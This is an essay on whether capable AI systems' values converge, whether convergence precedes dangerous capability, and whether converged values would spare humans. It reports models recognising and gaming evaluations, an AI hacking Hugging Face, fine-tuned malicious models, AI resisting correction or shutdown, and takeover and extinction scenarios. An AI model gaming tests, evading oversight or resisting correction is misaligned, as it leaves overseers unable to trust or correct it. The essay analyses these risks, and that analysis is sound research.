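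Training can also change values for the better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to encourage traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. According to OpenAI, the training data consisted of realistic conversations about subjects such as health, education and law, in which pressure or competing incentives made the trait harder to display. The trained model did better than a comparison model on over 80 percent of more than 50 benchmarks. Both models received the same amount of computing, so the improvement came from the content of the training rather than the amount.

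In these experiments, good behavior is more closely tied to how a model was trained than to how capable it is. Capability could still help, since a more capable model may better understand what its developers are trying to teach it. But such a model could also be better at working out what the grader will score highly, so the effect of capability depends on which of these the training rewards.

### When models suspect a test

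Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, which makes the evidence about their values harder to interpret. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and acknowledged that this makes the model's behavior in the real world harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) in which, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

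A low rate of bad behavior means much less if the model is nearly always suspicious. Imagine a model that never misbehaves when it suspects a test but misbehaves half the time when it does not. If it is suspicious in 96 percent of cases, the overall rate of misbehavior will be

0.96 × 0 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02

The test would show a rate of only 2 percent for a model that misbehaved 50 percent of the time when it thought the situation was real. The test result alone could not rule out that Mythos 5.2 is such a model, but there is no evidence that it is, and a model can suspect a test without changing what it does.

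Højmark and colleagues found that some models did act on their suspicions. One reasoned that it should side with users over graders because graders would reward that. It gave the same answer as a well-intentioned model, but for the reason the test was meant to detect. This is why the researchers preferred to change models' beliefs through training rather than through a prompt, which is more likely to make a model suspicious.

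Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but it may not reveal whether the model is aware of being graded. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one.

More capable models should be better at recognizing which answer a tester hopes to see, so their test results could become both better and more alike even if their goals did not. This is a problem for a convergence thesis. It probably does not explain the results of Mazeika and colleagues, since few testers would hope to find that a model valued one Japanese life as much as ten American ones. It is a much more plausible explanation when every model gives admirable answers.

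A model can also look worse than it is if it treats a scenario as fictional. It may break a rule that it would follow if someone could be hurt, just as people do things in video games that they would never do in real life. So some of the evidence against convergence may be unreliable too.

### Exceptions and tendencies

A convergence thesis that allows no exceptions is easy to refute. Betley and colleagues produced a version of GPT-4o that recommended enslaving humanity, which would have been impossible if every system with GPT-4o's general abilities had good values. Højmark and colleagues trained versions of one open model to please three different parties. So at these models' level of capability, people can build systems with similar abilities but different aims, including bad ones.

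But these researchers were trying to produce unusual models, so their success does not show that such models are likely to arise otherwise. Their findings are all compatible with a strong tendency toward harmless values, especially among commercial products, whose developers are trying to avoid such results. Estimating the strength of that tendency would require knowing how often ordinary training goes wrong, judged by how models behave in situations they do not recognize as tests. Even a small failure rate would matter if people built many dangerous systems.

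A tendency that depends on human writing and commercial incentives also lasts only as long as they do. It gives little protection against a developer who wants a harmful system, and it could weaken if training came to depend much more on reinforcement learning than on human writing.

Someone could reply that real convergence begins only at a level of intelligence that no existing system has reached. Experiments on current models cannot refute this claim, but for the same reason, good behavior in those models is not evidence for it.

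## Whether convergence would come in time

If convergence begins only at a level of intelligence that no existing system has reached, it protects people only if systems reach that level before they can do enormous harm.

### Two thresholds

Suppose we can rank systems on a single scale of capability. Let d be the level at which a system first has dangerous capability, and v the level at which its values converge. Assume for now that the values it converges on are good for people. Convergence then comes in time if

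v ≤ d

If v is higher than d, systems between the two levels can cause a catastrophe and may have goals that lead them to do so.

A convergence thesis can be true even if v is far from d. The version Armstrong attacks applies only to superintelligences. It could be correct and still allow a system that is brilliant at designing viruses but mediocre at writing novels to have any goal at all.

The weakest version of the convergence thesis claims only that goals approach the same end point as intelligence increases without limit. This is compatible with any goal at any particular level of intelligence. For example, a machine might want only paperclips until it was a million times as capable as all of humanity combined. If it began to care about people only then, its goals would still converge in the limit, but everyone would already be dead.

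### A worked example

Nobody knows where either threshold is, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. In a purely illustrative example with a five-level scale, danger begins at levels 1 to 5 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Convergence begins at those levels with probabilities 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2, and there is a 0.2 chance that it never happens.

If the two thresholds are independent, the chance that convergence comes in time is

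P(v ≤ d) = Σ P(d = k) × P(v ≤ k)

For each level k, this multiplies the chance that danger begins at k by the chance that convergence has begun by k, then adds up the results.

| Level k | Danger begins here | Convergence has begun by here | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.120 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
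| Total | 1.0 | | 0.355 |

Convergence is 80 percent likely to happen eventually, with a 35.5 percent chance that it happens in time and a 44.5 percent chance that it happens too late.

Suppose someone proves that convergence is inevitable, and that it happens at level 6 in the cases where it had seemed never to happen. The chance of eventual convergence rises from 80 to 100 percent, but the chance that it comes in time stays at 35.5 percent, because danger has always begun by level 5. Moving convergence one level earlier, or danger one level later, would raise the chance that it comes in time to 54 percent.

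### If the thresholds are linked

The two thresholds are probably correlated, since both depend on how minds develop as they become more capable. This correlation can make things better or worse.

Perhaps the same ability makes a system dangerous and makes its values converge. A deep understanding of people might do both, for example. The thresholds would then tend to fall at the same level. To find out how often they could coincide, take the smaller of the two probabilities at each level:

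0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.65

So a link of this kind could make convergence 65 percent likely to come in time. No other link could raise that figure further with these numbers, because danger has a 70 percent chance of beginning by level 3 and convergence has only a 35 percent chance. That leaves at least a 35 percent chance that danger comes first.

The thresholds could also be correlated without coinciding. Suppose their ranks match perfectly, so that convergence begins unusually early or late whenever danger does. The chance of convergence in time then falls to 10 percent, because convergence nearly always comes a level or two after danger, if at all. Similarly, a flight due to land after another could land first if only the other were delayed, but not if fog delayed both by an hour.

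A defender of convergence has to argue that whatever makes capable systems more dangerous also makes them wiser, or that the wisdom comes first. It is not enough to observe that capable systems tend to be both more dangerous and wiser.

### Danger from a few strong abilities

One reason to expect danger before convergence is that a system doesn't have to be good at everything to be dangerous. Dung considers it plausible that an AI could overpower humanity by being superior in some strategically important domains, without being a superintelligence. Carlsmith likewise requires superhuman skill at only some of the tasks that confer power, such as hacking and engineering. He deliberately sets this bar low, and accepts that some systems that clear it might not be very threatening, even together.

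The single scale of capability hides this unevenness. Bostrom notes that even a superintelligent agent might not be fully rational about means and ends in every domain. Suppose an AI becomes dangerous once it has any one of three abilities, say hacking, persuasion or biological engineering, but convergence requires all of three others, say understanding people, reasoning about ethics and reflecting on one's own goals. If each ability is equally likely to arrive at any of five levels of capability, independently of the rest, then on average the first dangerous ability arrives at level 1.8 and the last ability required for convergence arrives at level 4.2.

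This gap comes entirely from the difference between needing one ability and needing all three. It would shrink if the abilities tended to develop together, and vanish if they always did. General-purpose training does improve many abilities at once, so the real gap may be smaller than in this example. But a developer can also train a system especially hard on the abilities that are most profitable or easiest to grade, and moral reflection is unlikely to be one of them.

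A group of systems can also be dangerous even if no member is dangerous on its own. Carlsmith allows an advanced system to consist of many smaller ones interacting. Armstrong describes how, if AIs above a certain level always converged, someone might avoid convergence by keeping every AI below that level and linking them closely into a "superorganism". This superorganism could be highly capable and have any goal. Here v applies to each member and d to the whole group, so the group could become dangerous without any member reaching the threshold for convergence. The plan would fail if convergence depended on the intelligence of the group as a whole.

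Recent work on cryptography shows how far one ability can advance. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that its researchers developed using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

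By December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) had reported in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public, but restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those they use internally, from helping to develop new attacks.

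Developers also assess danger one domain at a time. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities.

None of this is a catastrophe, and the companies may be worried mainly about people misusing their models. But hacking is on Carlsmith's list of abilities, and models have already reached this level. Experiments show that a small amount of training can still make a capable model's values much worse. If convergence requires values that resist such changes, it has not kept up with models' hacking ability.

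At least one accident has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. An accident like this may reveal more about a system's caution than about its final goals, but convergence on good values would still be late in practice if systems lacked the caution to act on them.

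The danger threshold depends on the world as well as on the system. Carlsmith points out that the tasks that confer power can change dramatically as society and technology change. Anthropic and OpenAI support a faster move to new cryptographic standards that don't share the current ones' weaknesses, and they now plan to move in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Once everyone has moved, a system will need greater ability to do the same damage. In the worked example, this amounts to danger beginning at a later level, which helps whether or not values ever converge.

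### Why convergence might come first

The opposite order is also possible. Because language models learn from human writing first, they could talk sensibly about promises and cruelty long before they could find flaws in cryptography. If Railton is right about entanglement, good values might develop just as early.

Early agreement may not last, which is a separate problem from the gap between understanding and motivation. The two-threshold model assumes that values stay converged once they converge, and this could be false. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares moral reflection to walking, though it discusses people's moral views rather than AI systems' goals. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten meters in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. On this view, people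 agree as much as they do partly because they haven't reflected very much.

Power can also reveal hidden differences. Forethought gives the example of two theories of wellbeing, one that values pleasure and one that values getting what one wants. Today they recommend many of the same things, such as curing diseases, because good health serves both. With far more advanced technology, a life designed for the most intense pleasure might contain few meaningful desires, and the two theories would disagree completely about whether it was a good life.

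The same could be true of AI systems that learned from similar text. While they are weak, systems with slightly different goals may give the same sensible advice, and the differences may matter only when the systems can reshape the world. Their values would seem to converge at level 1 and then diverge at level 4. So someone who relies on early convergence also has to explain what would keep the values from diverging as capability grows.

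Müller and Cannon give a reason to think that danger comes later than it seems. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is. The general may realize that losing a battle is the best way to win the war. On their view, a system that threatened all of humanity would have to think like the general, so it would probably reconsider its goals too.

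Carlsmith's account partly supports them, since it requires a dangerous system to understand what power over people would achieve. Such a system should be able to predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. Systems that don't seek power can still do a lot of harm, but Carlsmith thinks people could contain that harm more easily because the systems would not try to stop them. A program that was superb at breaking codes but understood nothing else might therefore be below d after all.

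But a general can rethink every battle without asking whether the war is just, and many successful generals seem to have done so. Müller and Cannon themselves suggest that there may be a continuum, from intelligence that only serves a given goal, through intelligence that can widen its view somewhat, to unlimited reflection on goals. AI systems could become dangerous in the middle of this continuum and begin to converge only at the far end.

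Humans provide some evidence about the middle. Armstrong says the ethics of great scientists have been "all over the map". He lists Charles Darwin as very humanitarian, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare program, among the few who did something evil. Ishii understood power and its effects about as well as other people do, which is all that Carlsmith requires. So if broad understanding does bring good values, it apparently has to be broader than that of many highly capable humans.

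This evidence is limited, because people's goals may depend on biological drives that machines lack. Dung allows that intelligence and final goals could be independent in AI but not in humans. The reverse is also possible, because understanding might change a machine's goals more easily without those drives. But anyone who expects convergence at a human level of understanding has to explain why it would happen more reliably in machines than it does in people.

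### The path to the end point

So far the model has treated convergence as happening all at once. In Häggström's picture, a system's final goal instead moves along a path toward an end point. A convergence thesis describes where the path ends, but the timing condition also depends on how fast the goal moves and what the system does on the way.

Suppose a system's goal starts 100 units from a good end point and is safe once it comes within five. If each year of reflection halves the distance, the goal becomes safe after about 4.3 years. If the system reaches dangerous capability after two years, its goal is still 25 units away, and the system remains dangerous for another 2.3 years. At a 10 percent chance of catastrophe per year, the total risk over that period is about 22 percent.

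If developers increase the system's capabilities faster, so that it becomes dangerous after only one year, the unsafe period lasts 3.3 years and the risk rises to about 30 percent. This assumes that reflection takes as long as before. A system that thinks faster might also reflect faster, and its goals could then keep pace with its capabilities. But a system might become much better at its work without spending more time considering its final goals, especially if nobody trains it to do so.

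The goal may also change more slowly over time, because the system would have an instrumental reason to preserve it. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognize such reasons. If the system resisted changes to its goal more strongly as it became more capable, the goal could stop changing before it converged, so convergence would have to happen early.

When there are several possible end points, a system's starting goals matter too. The starting goals that lead to a particular end point form its basin of attraction. Starting in the right basin may not be enough, because two systems in the same basin could take very different routes. One might become steadily kinder, while the other might reflect just enough to reject the rules its developers taught it and only understand their purpose years later. If it became dangerous in the meantime, it could be worse than a system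 that had never reflected.

Some harm done before convergence would also be irreversible. Forethought warns that an early event could lock human society into a bad outcome, so that later generations could not create a very good future even if most of them wanted to. Similarly, an AI system that came to value human life after killing everyone could not undo the killing, though it could return stolen money or give back control of computers it had taken over.

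For this reason, late convergence still helps. In the example with a 10 percent annual risk, a system whose goals never improved would have about an 88 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over 20 years. If its goals converged after 2.3 dangerous years, the chance would fall to 22 percent, which is much lower but still far too high to rely on convergence alone. People would also have to contain the system during those years, or wait until its goals had converged before letting it become dangerous.

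## Whether the shared values would be good for humans

Even if convergence came in time and had no exceptions, machines could agree on values that have no place for humans. A simple test of a proposed set of shared values is to ask what would happen to the people alive at the time if very powerful machines adopted it.

### As much pleasure as possible

Hedonistic utilitarianism holds that the right act is whichever one produces the most pleasure minus suffering, no matter who feels it. Häggström describes a case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which this view leads to everyone's death. If the view is true and a superintelligence acts on it, the machine has strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it can into hedonium, the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains produce pleasure very inefficiently, so the machine would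 kill us and turn the material into hedonium.

If machines did not automatically adopt the true morality (that is, if the Moral Realism Tall Order failed), their builders might still be able to choose the machines' values. The builders would then have to decide between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests converting almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium but setting aside a small preserve for people, such as the Milky Way. The preserve would take up only about a billionth of 1 percent of the total, leaving about 100 billion galaxies for pleasure.

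Builders who cared about both goals might find this very attractive. A machine that had fully converged on hedonistic utilitarianism would not, because it would care about the amount of pleasure lost, not the proportion. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) cites an estimate that the Milky Way could support 10⁴⁵ digital people per century, living in computer simulations. If each of its roughly 100 billion stars supported an equal share, leaving us only the Sun would mean 10³⁴ fewer digital lives per century, or more than 10²⁴ for every person alive today. A strict utilitarian would consider this a terrible waste if those lives would have been happy.

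### An end to suffering

Machines might also start with values we approve of and reach a conclusion we hate. Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that fully respects our interests and that everyone acknowledges is better than us at ethics. It knows that we want all sentient beings to be happy, but it finds that they suffer far more than they realize, because evolution has made them good at deceiving themselves.

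The machine also finds that suffering has a special urgency that happiness lacks, which is why most of us think it matters more to help someone in pain than to make a happy person happier. It infers that, by our own standards, reducing suffering comes first. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that nonexistence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. People can't accept this because of what Metzinger calls existence bias, a drive to go on living at almost any cost.

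Metzinger offers this as a thought experiment, not a prediction, and he does not assume moral realism. The machine only tries to make our existing values consistent, so a machine that learned its values entirely from people could reach the same conclusion.

Existing people might survive, because anti-natalists, who think it is bad to bring people into existence, generally oppose killing. They want people to stop having children, so Metzinger's machine might try to persuade us to stop, though he predicts that humanity would immediately declare war on it. He also considers a happier version in which the machine alters our brains so that our lives become worth living, but wild animals would still suffer.

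In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor objects that the outcome depends on how the builders told the machine to do ethics. If it infers our values from our choices, it will never conclude that our attachment to life is a bias. If it works out what better-informed and more consistent versions of us would want, it could resolve our inconsistencies in many ways, which may not all lead to anti-natalism. People could also rule out anti-natalism in advance.

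Gloor's objection is persuasive, but if it is right, our safety depends on the builders' instructions. A convergence thesis was supposed to show that we would be safe whatever the builders did.

### Respect for agents

Kant held that we must treat rational beings as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Machines that converged on this principle could not turn people into hedonium, however much pleasure that would produce.

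In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) hopes to guarantee something similar with an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. In outline, Gewirth argues that an agent that acts for a purpose must regard that purpose as good. It can't act without some freedom and wellbeing, so it must regard these as necessary goods and claim a right to them. Other agents with purposes can make the same claim for the same reason, so it must grant them the same right.

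Kornai proposes turning this argument into a formally verified proof. If the proof succeeded, any AI that could follow it would have to accept the conclusion or contradict itself. Philosophers disagree about whether the argument works. An obvious objection is that needing freedom does not imply having a right to it, since a burglar needs an unlocked window but has no right to one.

If Kornai's argument works, it is fairly good news for existing people. But it shows only that machines will respect our freedom and wellbeing. Kornai does not assume that they will work for our benefit or preserve the rest of what we value, and sees this limited claim as an advantage because people disagree so much about morality. A machine with a richer moral view might think it best to get rid of everyone except one "Noah" family and start again.

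Machines might also fail to recognize us as agents. Few people worry about an earthworm's freedom when they use it as bait, and a machine might think of us similarly. Even a machine that did recognize us might not mind contradicting itself. Kornai observes that people live with contradictions all the time.

### Agreement among bargainers

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from bargaining. On his view, self-interested agents have reason to accept moral constraints because they all do better by cooperating, even if they care nothing for one another. Gauthier's bargainers know who they are and what they have to offer, whereas in John Rawls's alternative, people choose principles for their society without knowing what position they will have in it.

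Suppose machines can produce 1,000,000 units of goods alone and people can produce 10, but together they can produce 1,000,030. If they split the extra 20 units equally, people end up with 20 units instead of 10. If machines then learn to do everything that people contributed, cooperation no longer produces anything extra, and there is nothing to bargain over.

Gauthier says that bargainers must not begin by making others worse off for their own gain, but this rule might not protect even our original 10 units. A self-interested agent accepts the rule because it wants the others as partners, and a machine that has no use for us as partners could take all 10.

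Machines might converge on the rules they would choose knowing they are machines, or on the rules they would choose without knowing whether they were machines or people. We would be much safer with the second. "Machines will agree on fair rules" could describe either outcome, so a defender of convergence has to say which to expect.

### Would the correct values favor us?

The philosopher Tim Mulgan argues in *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) that it is "illicitly anthropocentric" to assume that no correct end point would allow machines to kill us. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with any goal. While trying to understand the universe, superintelligences might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, which might transform what they want. We might expect humans to worship a God who cares about humans, but we have no right to expect that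 machines would find such a God.

Mulgan adds that trying to build friendly machines could backfire. To benefit us reliably, a machine would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have goals that can fail and experiences that can be distressing. Mulgan thinks only a rational agent could understand this, and if Kant is right, the values of rational agents converge. A machine built to care about us might therefore be more likely than a simpler one to adopt a higher purpose in which we don't matter.

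This shows that correct values might not be friendly to humans, but not that they would probably be hostile. If people know any moral truths, the wrongness of killing innocent people is surely one of the best candidates. But we would probably believe this even if it were false, because a community that let its members kill one another freely would not last long.

Our treatment of other species is another reason for caution. Humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, according to Forethought, and chickens can't organize or speak up for themselves. Correct values might require people to live very differently without requiring them to die. Machines that shared our present values, including our attitude to less intelligent creatures, might treat us worse than machines with better values would.

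### An alien truth or too many answers

In the Forethought essay that compares moral reflection to walking, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. It requires people to want to do whatever is best, even if that turns out to be unexpected. Someone who wants to help the poor, and would carry on after learning that something else was better, does not meet this requirement.

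MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that such convergence will happen, whether or not moral realism is true. If moral realism is true, people are more likely to agree, but the correct view would probably strike most of them as weird or even alien. They might learn it and not care, or they might prefer not to learn it, like the paperclip maximizer that avoids studying ethics.

If moral realism is false, what people ought to do is closer to what they already want, but they have less reason to agree. Two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to settle what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They could also reflect differently. For example, one might give more weight to intuitions and the other to a theory's simplicity. MacAskill and Moorhouse call these choices free parameters, and see no reason why people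 who started in different places would set them all the same way.

The discussion is mainly about future people who have superintelligent AI advisers, and of its two arguments, the one from realism is harder to apply to AI systems. People would resist an alien truth because it conflicts with what they already want. A machine might have no such attachments, so it could accept the truth more readily. That would make convergence more likely but friendliness less likely, because the machine would be acting on a view that most people find alien.

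The argument from antirealism applies more directly, since machines could have more varied starting points than people do. Today's language models are a partial exception because they learn from similar text. But MacAskill and Moorhouse set a much higher standard than friendliness. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so even a small disagreement could mean losing much of it.

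Suppose two machines reflect separately on ten moral questions and have an 80 percent chance of agreeing on each. Their chance of agreeing on all ten is only about 11 percent. But if nine of the questions are about which pleasures are best and only one affects whether people survive, disagreement on the nine is harmless to us. Machines could agree far less than MacAskill and Moorhouse want and still all be safe.

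Defenders of convergence can appeal to moral realism to explain why very different machines would agree, but then they have less idea of what the machines would agree on. Without realism, a machine that starts with human values may stay closer to them, but machines that start with other values have less reason to adopt human ones.

### Two meanings of catastrophe

Suppose machines converged on the true morality and it required human extinction. That would be a catastrophe if the word means that people die or lose control of their future, but not if it means that the future loses most of its value.

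Carlsmith uses the second meaning. He defines an existential catastrophe, loosely, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilization. He assigns a probability of 95 percent to the last of his six steps, which goes from humanity's permanent disempowerment to this loss of value. He acknowledges that people who expect intelligent systems to converge on the right objectives could be more optimistic about whether disempowerment would lead to that loss.

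His original estimates for the first five steps multiply to about 5.4 percent, and the final step brings the total down to 5.1 percent. Someone who was 90 percent sure that the machines would create a very valuable future might lower the estimate for the final step to 10 percent. The chance of an existential catastrophe would then be about 0.5 percent, but the chance that humanity permanently loses power would still be about 5.4 percent.

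The table shows what each end point could mean for people. If an end point were the true morality, its outcomes for people would not count as a loss of value.

| End point | People alive at the time | Later generations | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most pleasure | Die, unless someone secures a preserve | None outside a preserve | Lost |
| Least suffering | May live out their lives | None, unless machines can make life worth living | Lost, unless people freely agree |
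| Respect for agents | Safe if machines recognize them as agents | Can continue | Kept over their own lives, at least |
| Agreement among bargainers | Safe while they have something to offer | Depend on the same condition | Shrinks with bargaining power |

Several philosophers lean toward judging the outcome by how good it would be. Müller and Cannon write that if ending humanity were the most ethical course, we should probably not call it a risk. They think there are some arguments for ending humanity, and note that it might not involve harming anyone, but they do not advocate it. Dung says that if a moral superintelligence caused our extinction because extinction was good, we probably ought not to resist.

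The case for this standard is that what is best should not depend on which species benefits. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined "humanity" in a similarly species-neutral way, as Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include a machine that killed and replaced us. Human control also doesn't guarantee a good future. MacAskill estimates that, if we survive, the expected value of the future is only 5 to 10 percent of what it could have been.

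The case for the human standard begins with how humanity would go extinct. Torres notes that nearly everyone thinks extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Even most people who think it would be better if humanity no longer existed agree. Torres considers a machine that persuades everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. Torres sees nothing bad in this if the arguments are good and nobody is coerced. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". People who disagree about this can still agree that killing everyone would be terrible.

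Consent matters for control as well. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, and does not claim that humans have a deep right to power over them. But he wants people to choose to share power knowingly, rather than have machines force it on them. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three senses of "disempowerment", many of which could fall well short of existential catastrophe.

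There is also a practical reason to prefer the human standard. We might be unable to tell a machine that had correctly discovered that we ought to die from one that had made a mistake. We would be relying on its moral judgement, and if it were wrong, we could not correct the error once we were dead.

Someone who uses "catastrophe" only for a loss of value should say so, because most people would take the claim that AI will not cause a catastrophe to mean that it will not kill them.

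### How much friendliness is enough?

Even slight concern for people could be enough to make the machines' values good for us, because we need very little compared with what a superintelligence might control. Whether it is enough depends partly on how that concern changes as our needs are met.

Suppose a machine controls R units of resources and gives h of them to people. It values each unit spent on its main goal at 1 and each unit spent on people at w. The total value, by its own standard, is

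V = (R − h) + w × h

If w is less than 1, the machine does best by giving people nothing. This is true even if w is 0.99, because every unit still does slightly more good elsewhere.

Now suppose that the first few units given to people matter a great deal and later ones matter less and less. One simple way to represent this uses the natural logarithm:

V = (R − h) + w × ln h

An extra unit for people is now worth w/h, so the machine keeps giving until h equals w. If it controls 100 billion stars and w is 1, people get only one of them, but that would be enough to keep the Sun.

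MacAskill and Moorhouse reason similarly about people. Selfish wants are usually easier to satisfy than altruistic ones, so extremely rich people with even a weak wish to promote the good might spend almost all their wealth on it. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that some selfish wants, such as a desire to collect galaxies, have no natural limit. Billionaires today give away only about 6 percent of what their wealth would earn in a year at a 5 percent return.

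People might also secure a reserve by trading for it. In Forethought's example, a group with common-sense values takes the Milky Way, total utilitarians take all the other galaxies, and each group gets nearly everything it wants. But people could make such a deal with machines only if people still had something to offer.

The kind of concern a machine has for humans matters as much as the amount. A machine that slightly preferred humans to exist might keep a few of us in a comfortable enclosure. One that cared only about human pleasure might keep our brains permanently sedated and happy. Humans would survive in both cases, but few people would call these values good for humans.

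Besides using resources, people who were spared and left free might threaten a machine's main goal if they could still switch it off or build a rival. A slight concern for people would then have to outweigh that risk as well as the value of a star. The risk would be greatest before the machine was secure, so it might kill people it would have spared a few years later.

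## How likely it is that all the conditions hold

Someone can find each of the four conditions fairly plausible and still doubt that they all hold, because several claims are usually much less likely to be true together than any one of them is alone.

### The moral-truth route in numbers

For convergence through moral truth to keep people safe, five things have to be true:

- R: there are moral truths.
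- K: nearly all the highly capable systems that people build come to know them.
- M: this knowledge moves nearly all of those systems strongly enough to override whatever else they want.
- T: all this has happened by the time the systems have dangerous capability.
- F: acting on the moral truth is good for humans.

The words "nearly all" bring in scope and reliability, and the last two items are timing and friendliness. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that all five are true is

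P(R) × P(K | R) × P(M | R, K) × P(T | R, K, M) × P(F | R, K, M, T)

Each factor is a probability that assumes the earlier conditions hold, and this assumption can make a big difference. For example, if machines come to know the moral truth, that is some evidence that it is easy to find, and therefore that they will find it early. The timing condition should therefore get a higher probability here than it would on its own.

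Purely for illustration, suppose the factors are 65, 80, 40, 40 and 50 percent:

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.04

The product of the five factors is about 4 percent, although none is below 40 percent. If all five were equal, each would have to be about 87 percent for the product to reach 50 percent, and about 99.8 percent for it to reach 99 percent.

This doesn't mean there is a 96 percent chance of catastrophe, because careful training or luck might still give machines harmless goals if moral truth fails to protect us. But because friendliness has a 50 percent probability in this example, there is also a 4 percent chance that machines act on the moral truth in time and that this is bad for humans.

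The table shows how the total changes if one factor rises and the others stay the same.

| Factor | Starting value | Total if 10 points higher | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 65% | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| Knowledge | 80% | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| Motivation | 40% | 5.2% | 10.4% |
| Timing | 40% | 5.2% | 10.4% |
| Friendliness | 50% | 5.0% | 8.3% |

Making a factor p certain multiplies the total by 1/p, so the smallest factors leave the most room for improvement. With these numbers, a proof of moral realism would raise the total less than good evidence for the conditions on motivation or timing. That evidence may also be easier to get, since researchers can study how systems develop but can't test by experiment whether there are moral truths.

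### What philosophers believe

One way to choose less arbitrary numbers is to use expert opinion. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. About 65 percent of the metaethicists surveyed, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned toward moral realism. They were more divided on motivation, with about 41 percent favoring internalism and 45 percent externalism.

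Philosophers in general are just as divided about motivation. According to PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, 41 percent of the 1,429 respondents to this question favored internalism and 39 percent externalism, while 12 percent were undecided and 6 percent thought the question too unclear to answer. From the 2009 survey to this one, support for internalism in comparable departments fell by about five points, and support for externalism rose by about three.

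Realism and internalism go together less often than they would if they were independent, so multiplying 65 percent by 41 percent to get a 27 percent chance that both are true gives too high a figure. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*, which covers the 2009 survey, gives a correlation of 0.194 between moral realism and externalism. This may be because it is easy to see why moral judgements motivate people if they express attitudes, as some antirealists believe. It is harder to see why they would if they are beliefs about facts, so a realist may conclude that the motivation comes from somewhere else.

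For a rough idea of how much this matters, we can treat both questions as yes-or-no questions and assume that metaethicists in 2020 showed a link of the same strength. If I is internalism and r is the correlation, then

P(R and I) = P(R)P(I) − r√(P(R)(1 − P(R))P(I)(1 − P(I))) ≈ 0.27 − 0.05 = 0.22

About 22 percent of metaethicists would then hold both views, and only about 34 percent of the realists would be internalists.

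Even that figure doesn't measure what the argument needs, because many internalists hold only weaker forms of the view, and the argument needs moral motivation to outweigh other motives nearly every time. The illustration's 40 percent for motivation is therefore a different quantity from the survey's 41 percent, and someone who started from the survey might well choose a lower number. But externalism doesn't rule out moral motivation. A machine could know the moral truth and also happen to care about it, perhaps because people trained it to, though much of its motivation would then be due to the training.

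The share of experts who lean toward a view also differs from the probability that the view is true. If the 65 percent who favor realism were each 60 percent confident in it, and everyone else were 20 percent confident, the experts' average confidence would be only 46 percent.

### An optimistic estimate

Some people are much more hopeful about this route. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, so if there are moral facts, these agents will tend to have true moral beliefs. The post also claims that believing something is wrong gives an agent a very good reason, and a motive, not to do it, and concludes that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral.

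A reader objected that these steps describe only tendencies, which might become reliable only at a level of intelligence far above what it takes to disempower humanity. Tendencies also weaken when one depends on another. Suppose intelligence correlates with true moral beliefs at 0.5, and true moral beliefs correlate with moral goals at 0.5. If beliefs are the only link between intelligence and goals, then intelligence correlates with moral goals at 0.25.

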